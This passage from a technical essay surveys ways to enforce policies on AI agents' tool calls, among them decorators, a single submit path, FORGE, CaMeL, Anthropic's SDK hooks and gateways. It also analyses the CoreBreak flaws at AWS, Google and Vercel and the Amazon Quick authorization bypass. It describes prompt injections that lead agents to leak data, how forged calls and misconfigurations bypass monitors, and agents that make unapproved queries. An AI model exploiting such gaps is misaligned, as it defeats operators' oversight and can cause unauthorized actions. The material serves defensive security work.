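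Stinner earlier described one such alternative in *Add a frozendict builtin type*. PyPy, another implementation of Python, ran the restricted code in a process with no privileges and sent each system call to a second process for checking. If the code damages the first process, it still has no direct access to the machine.

Audit hooks, added in Python 3.8, seem to offer another way to keep the check inside the Python process. Under *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced them, the interpreter notifies a hook before operations such as opening a file, importing a module or connecting to the network. The hook can record the event, raise an exception to stop the operation or end the process. A program can add hooks but cannot remove or replace them through the interface. Dower rejected putting the hooks in a separate module because an attacker could replace that module with a single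 line of code.

Even so, Dower did not propose the hooks as a sandbox. He wrote that every past attempt to sandbox the standard interpreter had failed, because Python itself needs the features that a sandbox would have to restrict. For example, an attacker can abuse the ability to compile text into code, but Python needs it to import modules from source. He considered detection more important than early prevention during an intrusion, because prevention tends to push attackers towards methods that are harder to detect.

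The hooks also can't detect an ordinary function call, because it raises no audit event. A hook could detect the connection to the payment provider but not the call to `send_refund`.

In 2021, a hacking competition used audit hooks as a sandbox anyway, and Python's security team received several reports of ways around it. On Python's issue tracker, Stinner (vstinner, 2021) explained that such a sandbox works as a deny list, so an attacker can exploit any operation for which Python raises no event. He asked for a plain warning in the documentation. Linux's hooks can have gaps too, but the programs they restrict cannot write to the memory where the hooks are stored.

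Java had a built-in check of this sort for much longer. Its Security Manager could refuse operations such as opening a file, and it ran in the same virtual machine as the code it restricted. JEP 486, a proposal to change the Java platform, permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025. The stated reasons were that few people used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain. The Java case is weaker evidence for Son than pysandbox is, because those reasons concern whether the mechanism was worth keeping more than whether it could work.

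### When the model can only request tools

A model that can only emit structured tool calls cannot skip an import or assign a new function. Son treats the agent as the attacker, including an agent that has read a malicious web page, but if that agent is limited to structured calls, they still go through the wrapper, whatever the page leads it to write. A decorator will then stop a refund that an attacker has induced as well as a mistaken one, provided that the policy covers it. Mellafe Zuvic assumes this cooperative loop, and many agents fit it.

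Like a tool that runs Python in the same process, shell and file-writing tools may be able to bypass this protection. A shell command may reach the payment key or the program's files, and a tool that writes files may be able to change source code that the program will load when it next starts. Son's example of the missing import passes the model's output straight to the system shell, so the decorator can't protect that agent. It is still useful for agents that have no tools that can bypass it.

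### One function that owns execution

The accidents in ordinary code mostly happen because tools are functions that any code can call. Agent OS Kernel, a small open-source project unrelated to any operating system's kernel, separates a tool's description from the code that carries it out. Its developers advertise that it has "no decorator to forget and no bypass path".

In this design, the `send_refund` that the model sees is only a record with a name, a description, a list of parameters and an action type such as `refund.send`. The code that contacts the payment provider moves into a separate component called a provider, as Agent OS Kernel's *Guides* describe for custom actions. According to the source code in Agent OS Kernel's *API Reference*, the agent loop turns the model's call into a request and passes it to one function, `submit`, which does the following:

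1. It checks that the request names an action and a target, here the order number.
2. It compares the request with the policy and denies it if no rule matches.
3. It looks up the provider for the action.
4. It runs the provider.
5. It writes a log record and returns a result with the status "OK", "DENIED" or "ERROR".

If a developer adds a refund tool and forgets the policy, calls to the tool are now denied. The loop holds no raw function to call by mistake, and a refusal has its own status. This also helps when a second function, such as a web request, has the same effect, because the policy must permit that action separately.

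However, the built-in policy is too coarse for the shop. A rule can require a parameter to equal a fixed value, so it can permit refunds of exactly 90 euros but not refunds of up to 90 euros. The shop would have to supply its own policy object. The rules also compare the target as text, and the file provider then opens that path without first resolving it, so a path that matches the permitted pattern may lead to a file outside the permitted location. The remedy is to resolve the path before comparing it and to open the file that the check identified.

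An action may have taken effect even if its status is "ERROR". The function returns this status when a request is malformed or a provider is missing, in which case nothing ran, but also when a provider fails partway through, possibly after issuing the refund. The log distinguishes these cases, but `submit` records an executed action only after the provider finishes. If the process crashes after the refund is issued but before `submit` writes the record, the refund goes unrecorded. An exception inside the policy also leaves no record, but the action does not run.

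The separation between description and execution also has exceptions. A tool description can include a function that works out the request's target. The loop runs this function before `submit`, so the policy would not check any side effect in it. An optional undo layer copies a file before the policy has approved overwriting it. If the policy denies the request, the layer discards the copy, but it has already read the file without a check.

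More generally, the design assumes that all code in the process cooperates. Providers do not check authorization because they are meant to receive only approved requests, so any code with a reference to the refund provider can run it directly. The code that builds the agent loop can substitute another function for `submit`, an option meant for the undo layer. The kernel also exposes its policy through a property marked as read-only, but the property returns the live policy object, and callers can add rules to its list. The single submit path is clearly better than a decorator at preventing honest mistakes. Hostile code in the process can bypass either one just as easily, because it can access the gate, the providers and the payment key.

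### What Microsoft documents about its toolkit

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that checks agents' actions against policies (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement compared controlling agents' actions to the problem that operating systems solved with kernels, privilege rings and isolated processes. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that agents could not reach the component that checks them.

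Microsoft's technical documents make a more modest claim. *Architecture* describes the operating-system vocabulary as a familiar model for governing agents and says the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, as it is for LangChain, CrewAI and other Python frameworks. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as application middleware, not as isolation by an operating-system kernel or hardware. Microsoft and Son agree about where the check runs but disagree about whether that is good enough.

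Microsoft also documents ways the check can be absent without any attack. The toolkit refuses an action if an error occurs during policy evaluation, but it allows every action if a developer loads no policies. A dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The document credits an outside security review by the company Periculo with identifying this risk.

According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, the same review found that rules that refer to tools by name can miss a tool registered under an unexpected name. Microsoft's remedy for both problems is a strict mode that denies anything without an explicit rule, and commands that show which policies are in force. The shop would want strict mode from the first day, because without it a new tool called `customer_credit` would pass a rule that forbids only `send_refund`.

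For high-security deployments, Microsoft advises running each agent in its own container, with the toolkit inside. The container limits what a compromised agent can do to other agents and to the rest of the machine. But the agent and the toolkit still share a process, so hostile code in that process can remove the check. If the container also holds the payment key, that code can send refunds if the network rules let it contact the payment provider.

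## Holding the tools behind a monitor: FORGE and CaMeL

A developer who protects tools with decorators has to remember to decorate each one. Two research systems use a single enforcement point instead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which wraps the dispatcher and so also checks tools added later. In CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a program instead of calling tools, and a separate interpreter that holds the tool functions runs the program.

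### How FORGE decides on a call

FORGE records each session as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is an event, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. For example, FORGE links each message from the model to all the messages the model had received.

Developers write the policy in Datalog, a rule language from database research. A Datalog program starts with known facts and derives every further fact that its rules support. Anything it cannot derive counts as false. The shop could use these rules:

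```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first rule marks untrusted input, such as a customer's e-mail, as tainted. The second extends the mark to any event that depends on a tainted one, however long the chain of events. The third denies a tainted refund that nobody has approved. If the e-mail leads the model to write a message, and the message leads to a refund request, the request is tainted too. A policy that checks only the call could not detect the taint, because `send_refund(A-1001, 90)` looks the same whatever prompted it.

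Evaluating a Datalog policy on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single answer. Rules may call outside functions, including a language model that classifies text, but a decision that uses the model is only as reliable as its classifications.

When the agent attempts an action, FORGE does the following:

1. A wrapper suspends the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. The monitor waits until the policy engine has received every event on which that message depends.
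3. The monitor gathers facts about the action and its arguments, the authenticated user and the session's history.
4. The policy engine derives everything that follows from those facts.
5. If the result includes a denial, FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation to the agent. If it includes only an allow decision, the action runs. If it includes neither, FORGE applies a default that the developer has chosen.

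The wait in step 2 is necessary because events reach the policy engine as a stream. Without the wait, the engine might evaluate the refund before receiving the customer's e-mail.

The default applies to any tool without a rule. The shop's three rules can only deny, so no refund could go through unless the default were "allow". That default would make the rules a list of exclusions, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. The shop should add rules that allow specific refunds and set the default to "deny".

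### From the dispatcher to the HTTP client

FORGE wraps the functions that dispatch tool calls in the agent frameworks LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Langroid. It uses aspect-oriented programming, which adds code around chosen methods without editing the rest of the program. If a colleague adds `send_partial_refund` and forgets the decorator, the model's calls to it still go through the monitor, because they start in the wrapped dispatcher. To support another framework, a developer has to find and wrap its dispatch function.

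This doesn't help when `close_complaint` calls `send_refund` directly, so FORGE also wraps the request-sending methods of `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for web traffic. If `send_refund` uses either library, the monitor checks its request to the payment provider, no matter which function started the refund. The shop would need a separate rule for these requests, because the wrapper receives a web request instead of a tool call with an order and an amount.

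The monitor can also add a credential to an HTTP request it has approved, so the shop could give the payment key only to the monitor.

Palumbo and colleagues promise that an action never runs if the policy denies it. On its own, this is the weaker rule from the first section. But they also assume complete mediation, so with a default of "deny", every relevant action needs an allow decision before it runs.

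The other assumption is that the recorded facts are accurate. If FORGE records a dependency that doesn't exist, it may block a legitimate refund. If it misses a real one, the check still runs but may allow a refund it should have refused. FORGE can miss a dependency when a wrapped method starts several tasks at once and they produce events before FORGE has recorded them.

Complete mediation also has gaps, because code that writes directly to a network socket, or uses a web library that FORGE hasn't wrapped, avoids the check. Developers can wrap that route as well or block it from outside the process. The wrappers also run in the agent's own process, where hostile code can remove them as easily as it could remove a decorator. The policy engine verifies credentials itself, so hostile code can't just claim to be another user, but it can bypass the engine. Palumbo and colleagues count the wrappers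 as part of the trusted computing base and exclude policies that would let an agent tamper with it.

### FORGE's results

The first experiment tested a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarize a document containing an instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address, supposedly for a compliance audit. In all five trials without FORGE, the agent sent the plans even though its prompt included an instruction not to leak data. With FORGE, the plans did not leak under any of the three policy configurations, and the agent completed a harmless e-mail task every time. Five trials with one small model and one attack are weak evidence, but the outcome is what one would expect from the rules.

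A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with attacks hidden in the tools' results. Palumbo and colleagues ran each configuration five times with GPT-4o, giving 4,745 attacked runs per configuration. In the results below, the prompt also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

| Defence added | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time per run |
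| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| A model preselects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE with the policy of FIDES, an earlier system | 33.2% | 0.3% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 0.2% | 7.7 s |

The attack figures for FORGE leave out attempts that the monitor blocked completely. AgentDojo counts some of these as successes, and including them would raise the figures to 0.6% and 0.9%.

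Both FORGE configurations use the same monitor, so the difference in completed tasks comes from the policies. The FIDES policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. FORGE's own policy depends on where each argument came from, so the agent can still send a message to an address the user supplied. Even so, it lowers the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points.

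All ten attacks that still succeeded under FORGE's own policy aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. A recommendation needs no tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block. When the request was not repeated, another attack got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris in three runs. The monitor checked those bookings and allowed them because the policy had no rule on price, so these were failures of the policy's correctness.

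In customer service, FORGE sometimes helped agents finish their tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran 164 tasks from τ²-Bench, which simulates airline and retail customers, four times with each of three models. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2's success rate on airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

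The gain probably occurs because a refusal stops a mistake before it changes the customer's booking, and the explanation helps the agent correct itself. Of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked something, 52 still succeeded. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect from small Python checks on tool arguments and database records, which prevented errors that would have made a task unrecoverable.

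Task success is a poor measure of compliance, though. In the retail runs without FORGE, agents broke the shop's rules in 17 trials by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity. The benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks because it mostly scores the final state of the database.

Another experiment tested the check on web requests. Five cooperating agents worked on three questions about the effects of drugs, with five trials for each question. One agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unapproved query went through. The agents reached the right answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. The mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, because the agent had to obtain approval and repeat its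 query after each refusal. FORGE's median decision time was less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once on airline tasks.

Writing the policy can be harder than enforcing it. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's written rules into Datalog five times, then tested each translation on three tasks. Two translations did as well as the handwritten policy. Another failed all five trials of one task because it refused a cancellation that the airline permits. The team had checked the translations against recorded decisions, but the recordings contained no cancellation that should have gone through, so a rule that refused every cancellation would also have passed.

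### CaMeL's program and its interpreter

FORGE lets the model propose calls one at a time and checks each one. CaMeL has the model commit to a plan before it sees any untrusted content. It builds on Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The second, quarantined model has no tools.

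Suppose a shop employee asks the agent to settle the complaint about order A-1001. The planning model might write:

```python
complaint = read_complaint("A-1001")
amount = ask_quarantined("What refund is requested?", complaint)
send_refund("A-1001", amount)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL's interpreter runs such a program. Applied to this one, the steps are:

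1. The interpreter calls `read_complaint` and attaches tags to the text that record its source and who may read it.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `amount`, which keeps the tags.
3. Before calling `send_refund`, it gives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy function, which allows or denies the call.
4. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter runs the tool.

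A complaint containing "also refund order B-2002" cannot add a second refund, because the planning model never receives it. The complaint could still cause the quarantined model to return 900 instead of 90. To prevent that, the policy can reject amounts that come from a customer, or compare them with what the customer paid.

Untrusted text can also influence which part of the program runs. If the program has one branch for a full refund and another for a partial one, the complaint may determine which branch the interpreter takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count this as a breach of the plan, since both branches were already in it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model has no control over the plan itself.

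Tags can also be wrong when the program branches. Suppose the program runs either `send_refund("A-1001", 90)` or `send_refund("A-1001", 10)`, depending on the customer's text. Both amounts are written in the trusted program, so a tag that follows only the data marks either one as trusted and does not record the customer's influence on the choice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such defences, finds that tags of this kind are not enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values according to the conditions under which they were chosen, but the analysis does not model that mode.

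CaMeL checks its policies only when the interpreter reaches a call, so a plan may run for some time before a call is refused. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests every path through them. It can require that each plan that opens a support ticket also closes it. By Schneider's result, a monitor that only watches a program run cannot enforce this kind of rule, because the rule is not a safety property. CaMeLoT can only confirm that the plan includes the closing step, which may still fail when it runs. It also simplifies loops, which may lead it to reject some safe plans.

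### CaMeL's results and their cost

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the CaMeL team's own AgentDojo figures for two planning models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of 963 attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, one did. The share of completed tasks depended far more on the model:

| Task group | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini, high |
| --- | --- | --- |
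| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's released code to its own test setup. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, so the results are weaker evidence about its utility than about its security.

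One cause of the lost tasks is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can call the tool, look at the result and adjust. Because the planner needs to know the output format in advance, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of the return values to every tool in their tests, as the CaMeL team had done.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's authors, tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers enforced no policies on tool arguments, so these losses come from fixing the plan in advance. Policies could lower task success further by refusing legitimate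 calls.

Stronger models also need less help against the benchmark's attacks. None of the attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect weak attacks more than a resistant model, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. CaMeL's main advantage for such models is that its protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. That protection covers a single agent, and it can fail when one agent passes untrusted text to another as an instruction.

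### What each design has to trust

FORGE makes no assumption about why the model requests an action, so it works with an ordinary agent loop. It relies on its wrappers, its record of events, the policy engine and the policy. CaMeL relies on its interpreter, the tags and the policy functions, and it also treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted.

This last assumption matters for the shop. If an employee gives the request and the customer's complaint is data, CaMeL can keep the two apart. But if the customer talks to the agent directly, or an employee pastes the complaint into the request, the customer's words become part of the request and the planning model will read them as instructions. The customer can then ask for 900 euros, and only the refund policy can stop the payment.

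The designs also differ in which callers they can control. In CaMeL, the program can use a tool only through the interpreter, so the model cannot skip the check by writing different code. However, the interpreter does not check what happens inside the tool's own code. If the program calls `close_complaint`, the interpreter checks that call against the policy, but not the refund that `close_complaint` makes internally. FORGE can catch the refund at the HTTP library. Neither design controls a nightly retry job that runs in another process with its own copy of the payment key.

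### A permission callback that runs last

Commercial agent kits often let developers supply a permission callback, a function that decides whether a tool call may run. Whether the callback is also a single enforcement point depends on when the kit runs it.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents with Claude, gives the order in which the software evaluates a tool call:

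1. Hooks, which are functions that the developer attaches to events, can deny the call.
2. Deny rules can block it.
3. Ask rules can send it to the callback for confirmation.
4. The permission mode can approve it. One mode approves file edits in the working directory, and another approves almost everything.
5. Allow rules can approve it, and some harmless calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, need no rule.
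6. The callback, `canUseTool`, decides calls that are still open.

Suppose the shop puts its refund policy in the `canUseTool` callback, and a developer then adds the refund tool to the `allowedTools` setting. This approves every call to the tool at step 5, though the developer may have thought it only made the tool available to the model. When the model requests a refund of 900 euros, the allow rule matches and the refund runs without a policy check, even though the callback has no bug and nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's documentation warns that checks placed in the callback are "silently bypassed" in such cases.

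The six steps together may well settle every call that Claude requests, but the callback does not provide complete mediation because it does not run for every call. Settings elsewhere determine whether it runs for refunds, and someone can change them without touching the callback. The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning for two such configurations, one of which is a bare tool name in `allowedTools`. The warning does not block anything, and it does not cover allow rules that come from settings files. Developers can mark a custom tool so that no allow rule approves it, but some permission modes can still approve the call before the callback runs.

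Anthropic's remedy is to put the check in a `PreToolUse` hook. Hooks run at step 1, including for calls that a later step would approve automatically, and a hook's denial holds even in the mode that approves almost everything. The deny and ask rules still apply to calls that a hook allows, so a faulty hook cannot override them.

Like a wrapper around the dispatcher, the hook checks only what Claude requests, not what the tool's code does afterwards. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for a directory blocks Claude's file tools and recognized shell commands from writing there, but a script that Claude runs can still open the files itself. For that case, Anthropic refers developers to a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

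## Tool calls that skipped the check at AWS, Google and Vercel

The designs in the previous section check what a model asks for. In July 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel, which makes software for web developers, fixed agent software that could run a tool even though no model had asked for it. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, presented the pattern behind these flaws at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026 and named it CoreBreak.

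The flaws had different causes, and an attacker needed a different kind of access for each. In every case, the software treated data as a model's tool call, or as a person's approval of one, without verifying where the data had come from.

### A tool call with no model behind it

According to The Hacker News (2026), the vulnerable code ran tool calls without checking that a model had produced them. Anyone can write a function name and arguments in the right format, so correct formatting does not show that a call came from a model.

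Agent software has to accept some calls that the model made earlier. If a refund needs a manager's approval, for example, the software stores the call, waits for the answer and continues from the stored record. It therefore has to distinguish its own records from data that somebody else supplied in the same format.

Suppose the shop relies on two safeguards against excessive refunds. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, tells the model never to refund more than the customer paid, and a filter screens the text that enters and leaves the model. The system prompt only affects what the model writes, and the filter runs only when the model does. If a caller's data goes straight to the dispatcher, `send_refund(A-1001, 900)` runs and neither safeguard has any effect. Even a model that resists every prompt injection gives no protection, because the attacker doesn't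 have to deceive it.

The decorator described earlier would still have blocked this refund, because it sits between the dispatcher and the function. A wrapper around the dispatcher would also have blocked it, but only if the forged call had gone through the wrapper.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue that many flaws in agent systems repeat weaknesses of earlier computer systems. CoreBreak fits this view, since the system call wrappers that replaced the C library failed in much the same way because they relied on every call arriving by the usual route.

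### What an attacker needed in each product

The table gives each flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its severity under version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Product | What the attacker needed | Severity | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (CVE-2026-18830) | Valid credentials for the service | 8.6 | On AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
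| Google ADK for Python (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to change or add events in the session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July 2026 |
| Vercel's package for Codex (CVE-2026-64650) | Code already running in a Linux sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, 10 July 2026 |
| Vercel's package for OpenCode (CVE-2026-64651) | Code already running in a Linux sandbox | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, 10 July 2026 |

AgentCore is AWS's managed service for running agents. A customer's program sends it messages, and AWS runs the loop that calls the model and the tools. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes how an authenticated user could include a tool-use block, the structure a model uses to request a tool, in a request to the service. The loop could then run the named tool without consulting the model.

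AWS identified the sender of such a request but didn't check who had written the tool call inside it. In the shop, an employee's account might have permission to talk to the refund agent but not to issue refunds. The flaw could have let that employee write the refund tool call in the model's place.

The attacker could use only the tools the customer had configured for that agent, so an agent without tools was not at risk. AWS's servers now reject tool-use blocks from callers before the request reaches the loop, and customers did not have to install anything.

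Two Vercel packages connect the company's AI toolkit to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent runs in a sandbox, which restricts its access to the host machine, but some of its tools run on the host. A relay carries requests for those tools out of the sandbox.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database describes the same mistake in both packages (*CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*). The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. A command line does not prove a process's identity, so other code in the sandbox could pass the check. That code could then use whatever tools the host offered, which might look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. The relay acted for the code outside the sandbox, so the code did not have to break out.

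An attacker needed code running in the sandbox during an active session, and NVD gives malicious dependencies and build scripts as examples. This is not especially demanding, because coding agents routinely install and build other people's software. As a workaround, NVD suggests keeping these agents away from untrusted projects or giving them only harmless host tools.

Vercel removed the command-line test. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, one-time authorization for a tool name and input that the connecting software has observed in an event from the model. This closely resembles the guarantee in the first section, which requires a valid, unused decision for exactly this function and these arguments. But Vercel's authorization shows only that the model made the call, not that a policy permits it. If text in a project's files leads the coding agent to look up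 a secret, the relay will pass that request on.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw matters most for a particular system. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), Google rated its own flaw as needing no account and no special conditions to exploit. But the attacker has to get events into the session history, and how hard that is depends on how a developer has built the application.

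GitHub, which scored Vercel's flaws, rated the direct harm to the packages as low or absent but the possible harm to other systems as high. For a company whose coding agent can deploy software, the rating for other systems matters more than the overall score of 6.3. The AWS flaw scores 8.6 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) but 8.1 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), which uses an older version of the scale.

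The Hacker News notes that the advisories and CVE records contain no information on whether anyone exploited these flaws in a live system before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi told the outlet they had sent working demonstrations to the companies but had not published them.

### What a confirmation has to match

Google's flaw was in a feature meant to hold back dangerous calls. The September 2025 release notes, *google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025), announced an option for developers to require explicit confirmation before a tool runs. ADK holds the model's call until a person approves it. An attacker who could change or add events in the session history, the stored record of the conversation and its tool calls, could forge that approval and run the tool without permission.

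The forgery worked because ADK didn't compare the confirmation with what it was supposed to confirm. Google's patch added three checks, which any system of this kind needs:

- The tool must be registered to the agent that is about to run it. If the shop's complaints agent has only `send_refund`, a confirmation must not let it run the accounting agent's `change_payout_account`.
- The tool must actually require confirmation. If it doesn't, no call is waiting for an answer, and accepting the confirmation gives callers another way to start the tool.
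- The tool's name and arguments must match the original call in the session. Otherwise, a manager's approval of a 90-euro refund could release 900 euros.

These checks compare the confirmation with a record, so they are only as reliable as that record. *Trusted Message History*, from Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, gives a general rule for protecting it. Because an agent treats its message history as trusted input, the application should build that history itself or load it from storage that only the application can write to.

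The three checks also don't identify who approved the call. If a customer can send the message that counts as the manager's "yes", the tool, the requirement and the arguments may all match even though the manager never approved the call. The application has to authenticate the approver separately and make sure that each approval works only once, which a later section covers.

The same ADK release fixed a related flaw in resumable mode, an optional feature. In that mode, ADK accepted function calls inside user messages, which it now rejects, and could run them without calling the model. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google assigned a CVE number only to the forged-confirmation flaw because it affected the default configuration. A company that tracks security problems by CVE number would have missed the resumable-mode flaw, although upgrading to version 2.5.0 fixes both.

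OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists all earlier versions of ADK as affected because it has no information about when the flaw appeared. But Google introduced tool confirmation only in version 1.14.0, so attackers could have forged confirmations for at most about ten months before the fix.

In June 2026, Vercel also fixed a flaw, separate from the relay flaws, that let a client forge the approval needed to resume a tool call. The Hacker News reports that Vercel credited Anthropic's security team and its model Claude in connection with the fix. Vercel's toolkit now validates the tool's inputs again before resuming the call, and developers can turn on signed approvals.

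### Amazon Quick's hidden but working chat agents

Another AWS product, Amazon Quick, had a simpler flaw in March 2026 that required no forgery to exploit. Quick is a business intelligence service with AI agents that employees can talk to. Administrators can turn these agents off for some or all users with a feature called custom permissions.

*Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a test by Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security. Kao turned off all chat-agent features for an entire test account, then signed in as a non-administrator and sent a message directly to the service's API, the interface that programs use to contact it. The agent answered normally. The restriction had hidden the agent from the screen but did not block requests sent through the API.

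Fog Security submitted *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* (jcow, 2026) to AWS under the user name jcow. The report includes two tests that help to locate the fault. The bypass also worked with fresh credentials, so the cause was not an old session that had kept its former rights. The related operation that searches for agents correctly refused the same user under the same permissions, so the service could evidently apply the restriction, but the chat operation did not. Zhang and colleagues searched Linux for the same kind of omission.

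Administrators had no good alternative, because AWS's general access rules could not restrict chat agents in Quick and the only user role without access to them was limited to viewing dashboards. Quick also creates a default agent when a company activates the service, so there was an agent to reach even in accounts where nobody had built one.

Fog Security reported the problem on 4 March, and AWS finished deploying the fix on 12 March. The API now refuses the same request. AWS rated the severity as "none", published no advisory and did not notify customers. Kao objected that administrators had been unable to enforce their own restrictions and that AWS should have told them. He compared this to AWS describing a door as locked when it was only closed. In May, AWS told Help Net Security that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to take any action.

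Some evidence supports AWS's position. Kao found no access to other companies' accounts, and his test produced only a harmless answer. The default agent's access to data and actions depends on the user's permissions, so a user who reached it may not have gained any new data.

But a company may turn off AI agents because of what they could do, and AWS's security documentation lists several ways Quick's assistant can act outside the service. It can use connectors to other companies' products, call tools on remote MCP servers and run on a schedule. Kao didn't try any of these. Still, an administrator who had disabled the agents would have expected to prevent all of them, and a company that told an auditor its staff could not use AI agents would have been wrong. AWS could have defended a low rating more easily than a rating of "none".

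Until August, every new AI capability in Amazon Quick was available to all users on release, and administrators had to react afterwards. AWS then added a setting, described in *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026), that lets administrators restrict a whole category of capabilities. Quick denies new capabilities in a restricted category until an administrator allows them. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. It would not have prevented the flaw in March, because a default of "deny" has no effect on an operation that never checks permissions.

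### Checking the source and checking the permission

These failures call for two remedies. One is to authenticate the source of each call, so that the software runs only calls that came from the model. The other is to authorize each call when it runs, whatever its source. The shop's 90-euro order shows how the remedies differ. The policy in the table permits refunds up to what the customer paid and takes into account who is using the agent.

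| Refund call | Only a source check | Only a policy check at `send_refund` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 euros, forged by a caller | Refused | Refused |
| 90 euros, forged by a caller with permission to use the agent | Refused | Allowed |
| 900 euros, requested by a model that a complaint has misled | Allowed | Refused |
| 90 euros, requested by the model for a user whom the shop has barred | Allowed | Refused |

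A tool call needs both a source check and a policy check, because a model may request an action it isn't permitted to take, and a forged call may stay within the policy's limits. In the second row, the refund is small enough to pass the policy check, but neither the model nor anyone at the shop has decided that this customer should get one.

AgentCore needed the source check that AWS added, which rejects tool-use blocks supplied by callers. Callers can no longer use those blocks to bypass the model and the safeguards around it. Customers with dangerous tools should also authorize each call at the tool, because the model can still make a bad request. If they had done so before July, a forged call could have taken only the actions the policy already allowed.

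Vercel's relay serves one coding agent, so it has to recognize that agent's requests. The one-time authorizations now let it do so. Host tools that read secrets or deploy software also need a policy, for the same reason as in AgentCore.

In Google's ADK, a confirmation serves as permission to run a tool, so it needs both remedies at the same point. The application must verify that an authorized person gave the confirmation, and ADK must match it to the exact call before running the tool.

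The fix for Amazon Quick was to authorize users at the API, where the chat operation had to check the user's permissions before passing a message to the agent, even if the user had never opened the screen from which AWS had removed the agent. A better check of the message's source would not have helped, because the service already knew which user had sent the message, and that user had really written it.

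## A gateway in front of the tool server, and what its refusals reveal

Amazon Quick had to check permissions at its API because users could call it without going through the screen. A gateway applies the same principle to an agent's tools. It is a separate program that receives every tool call the agent makes and holds the only connection to the tools. The gateway compares each call with the policy, then forwards it or returns a refusal.

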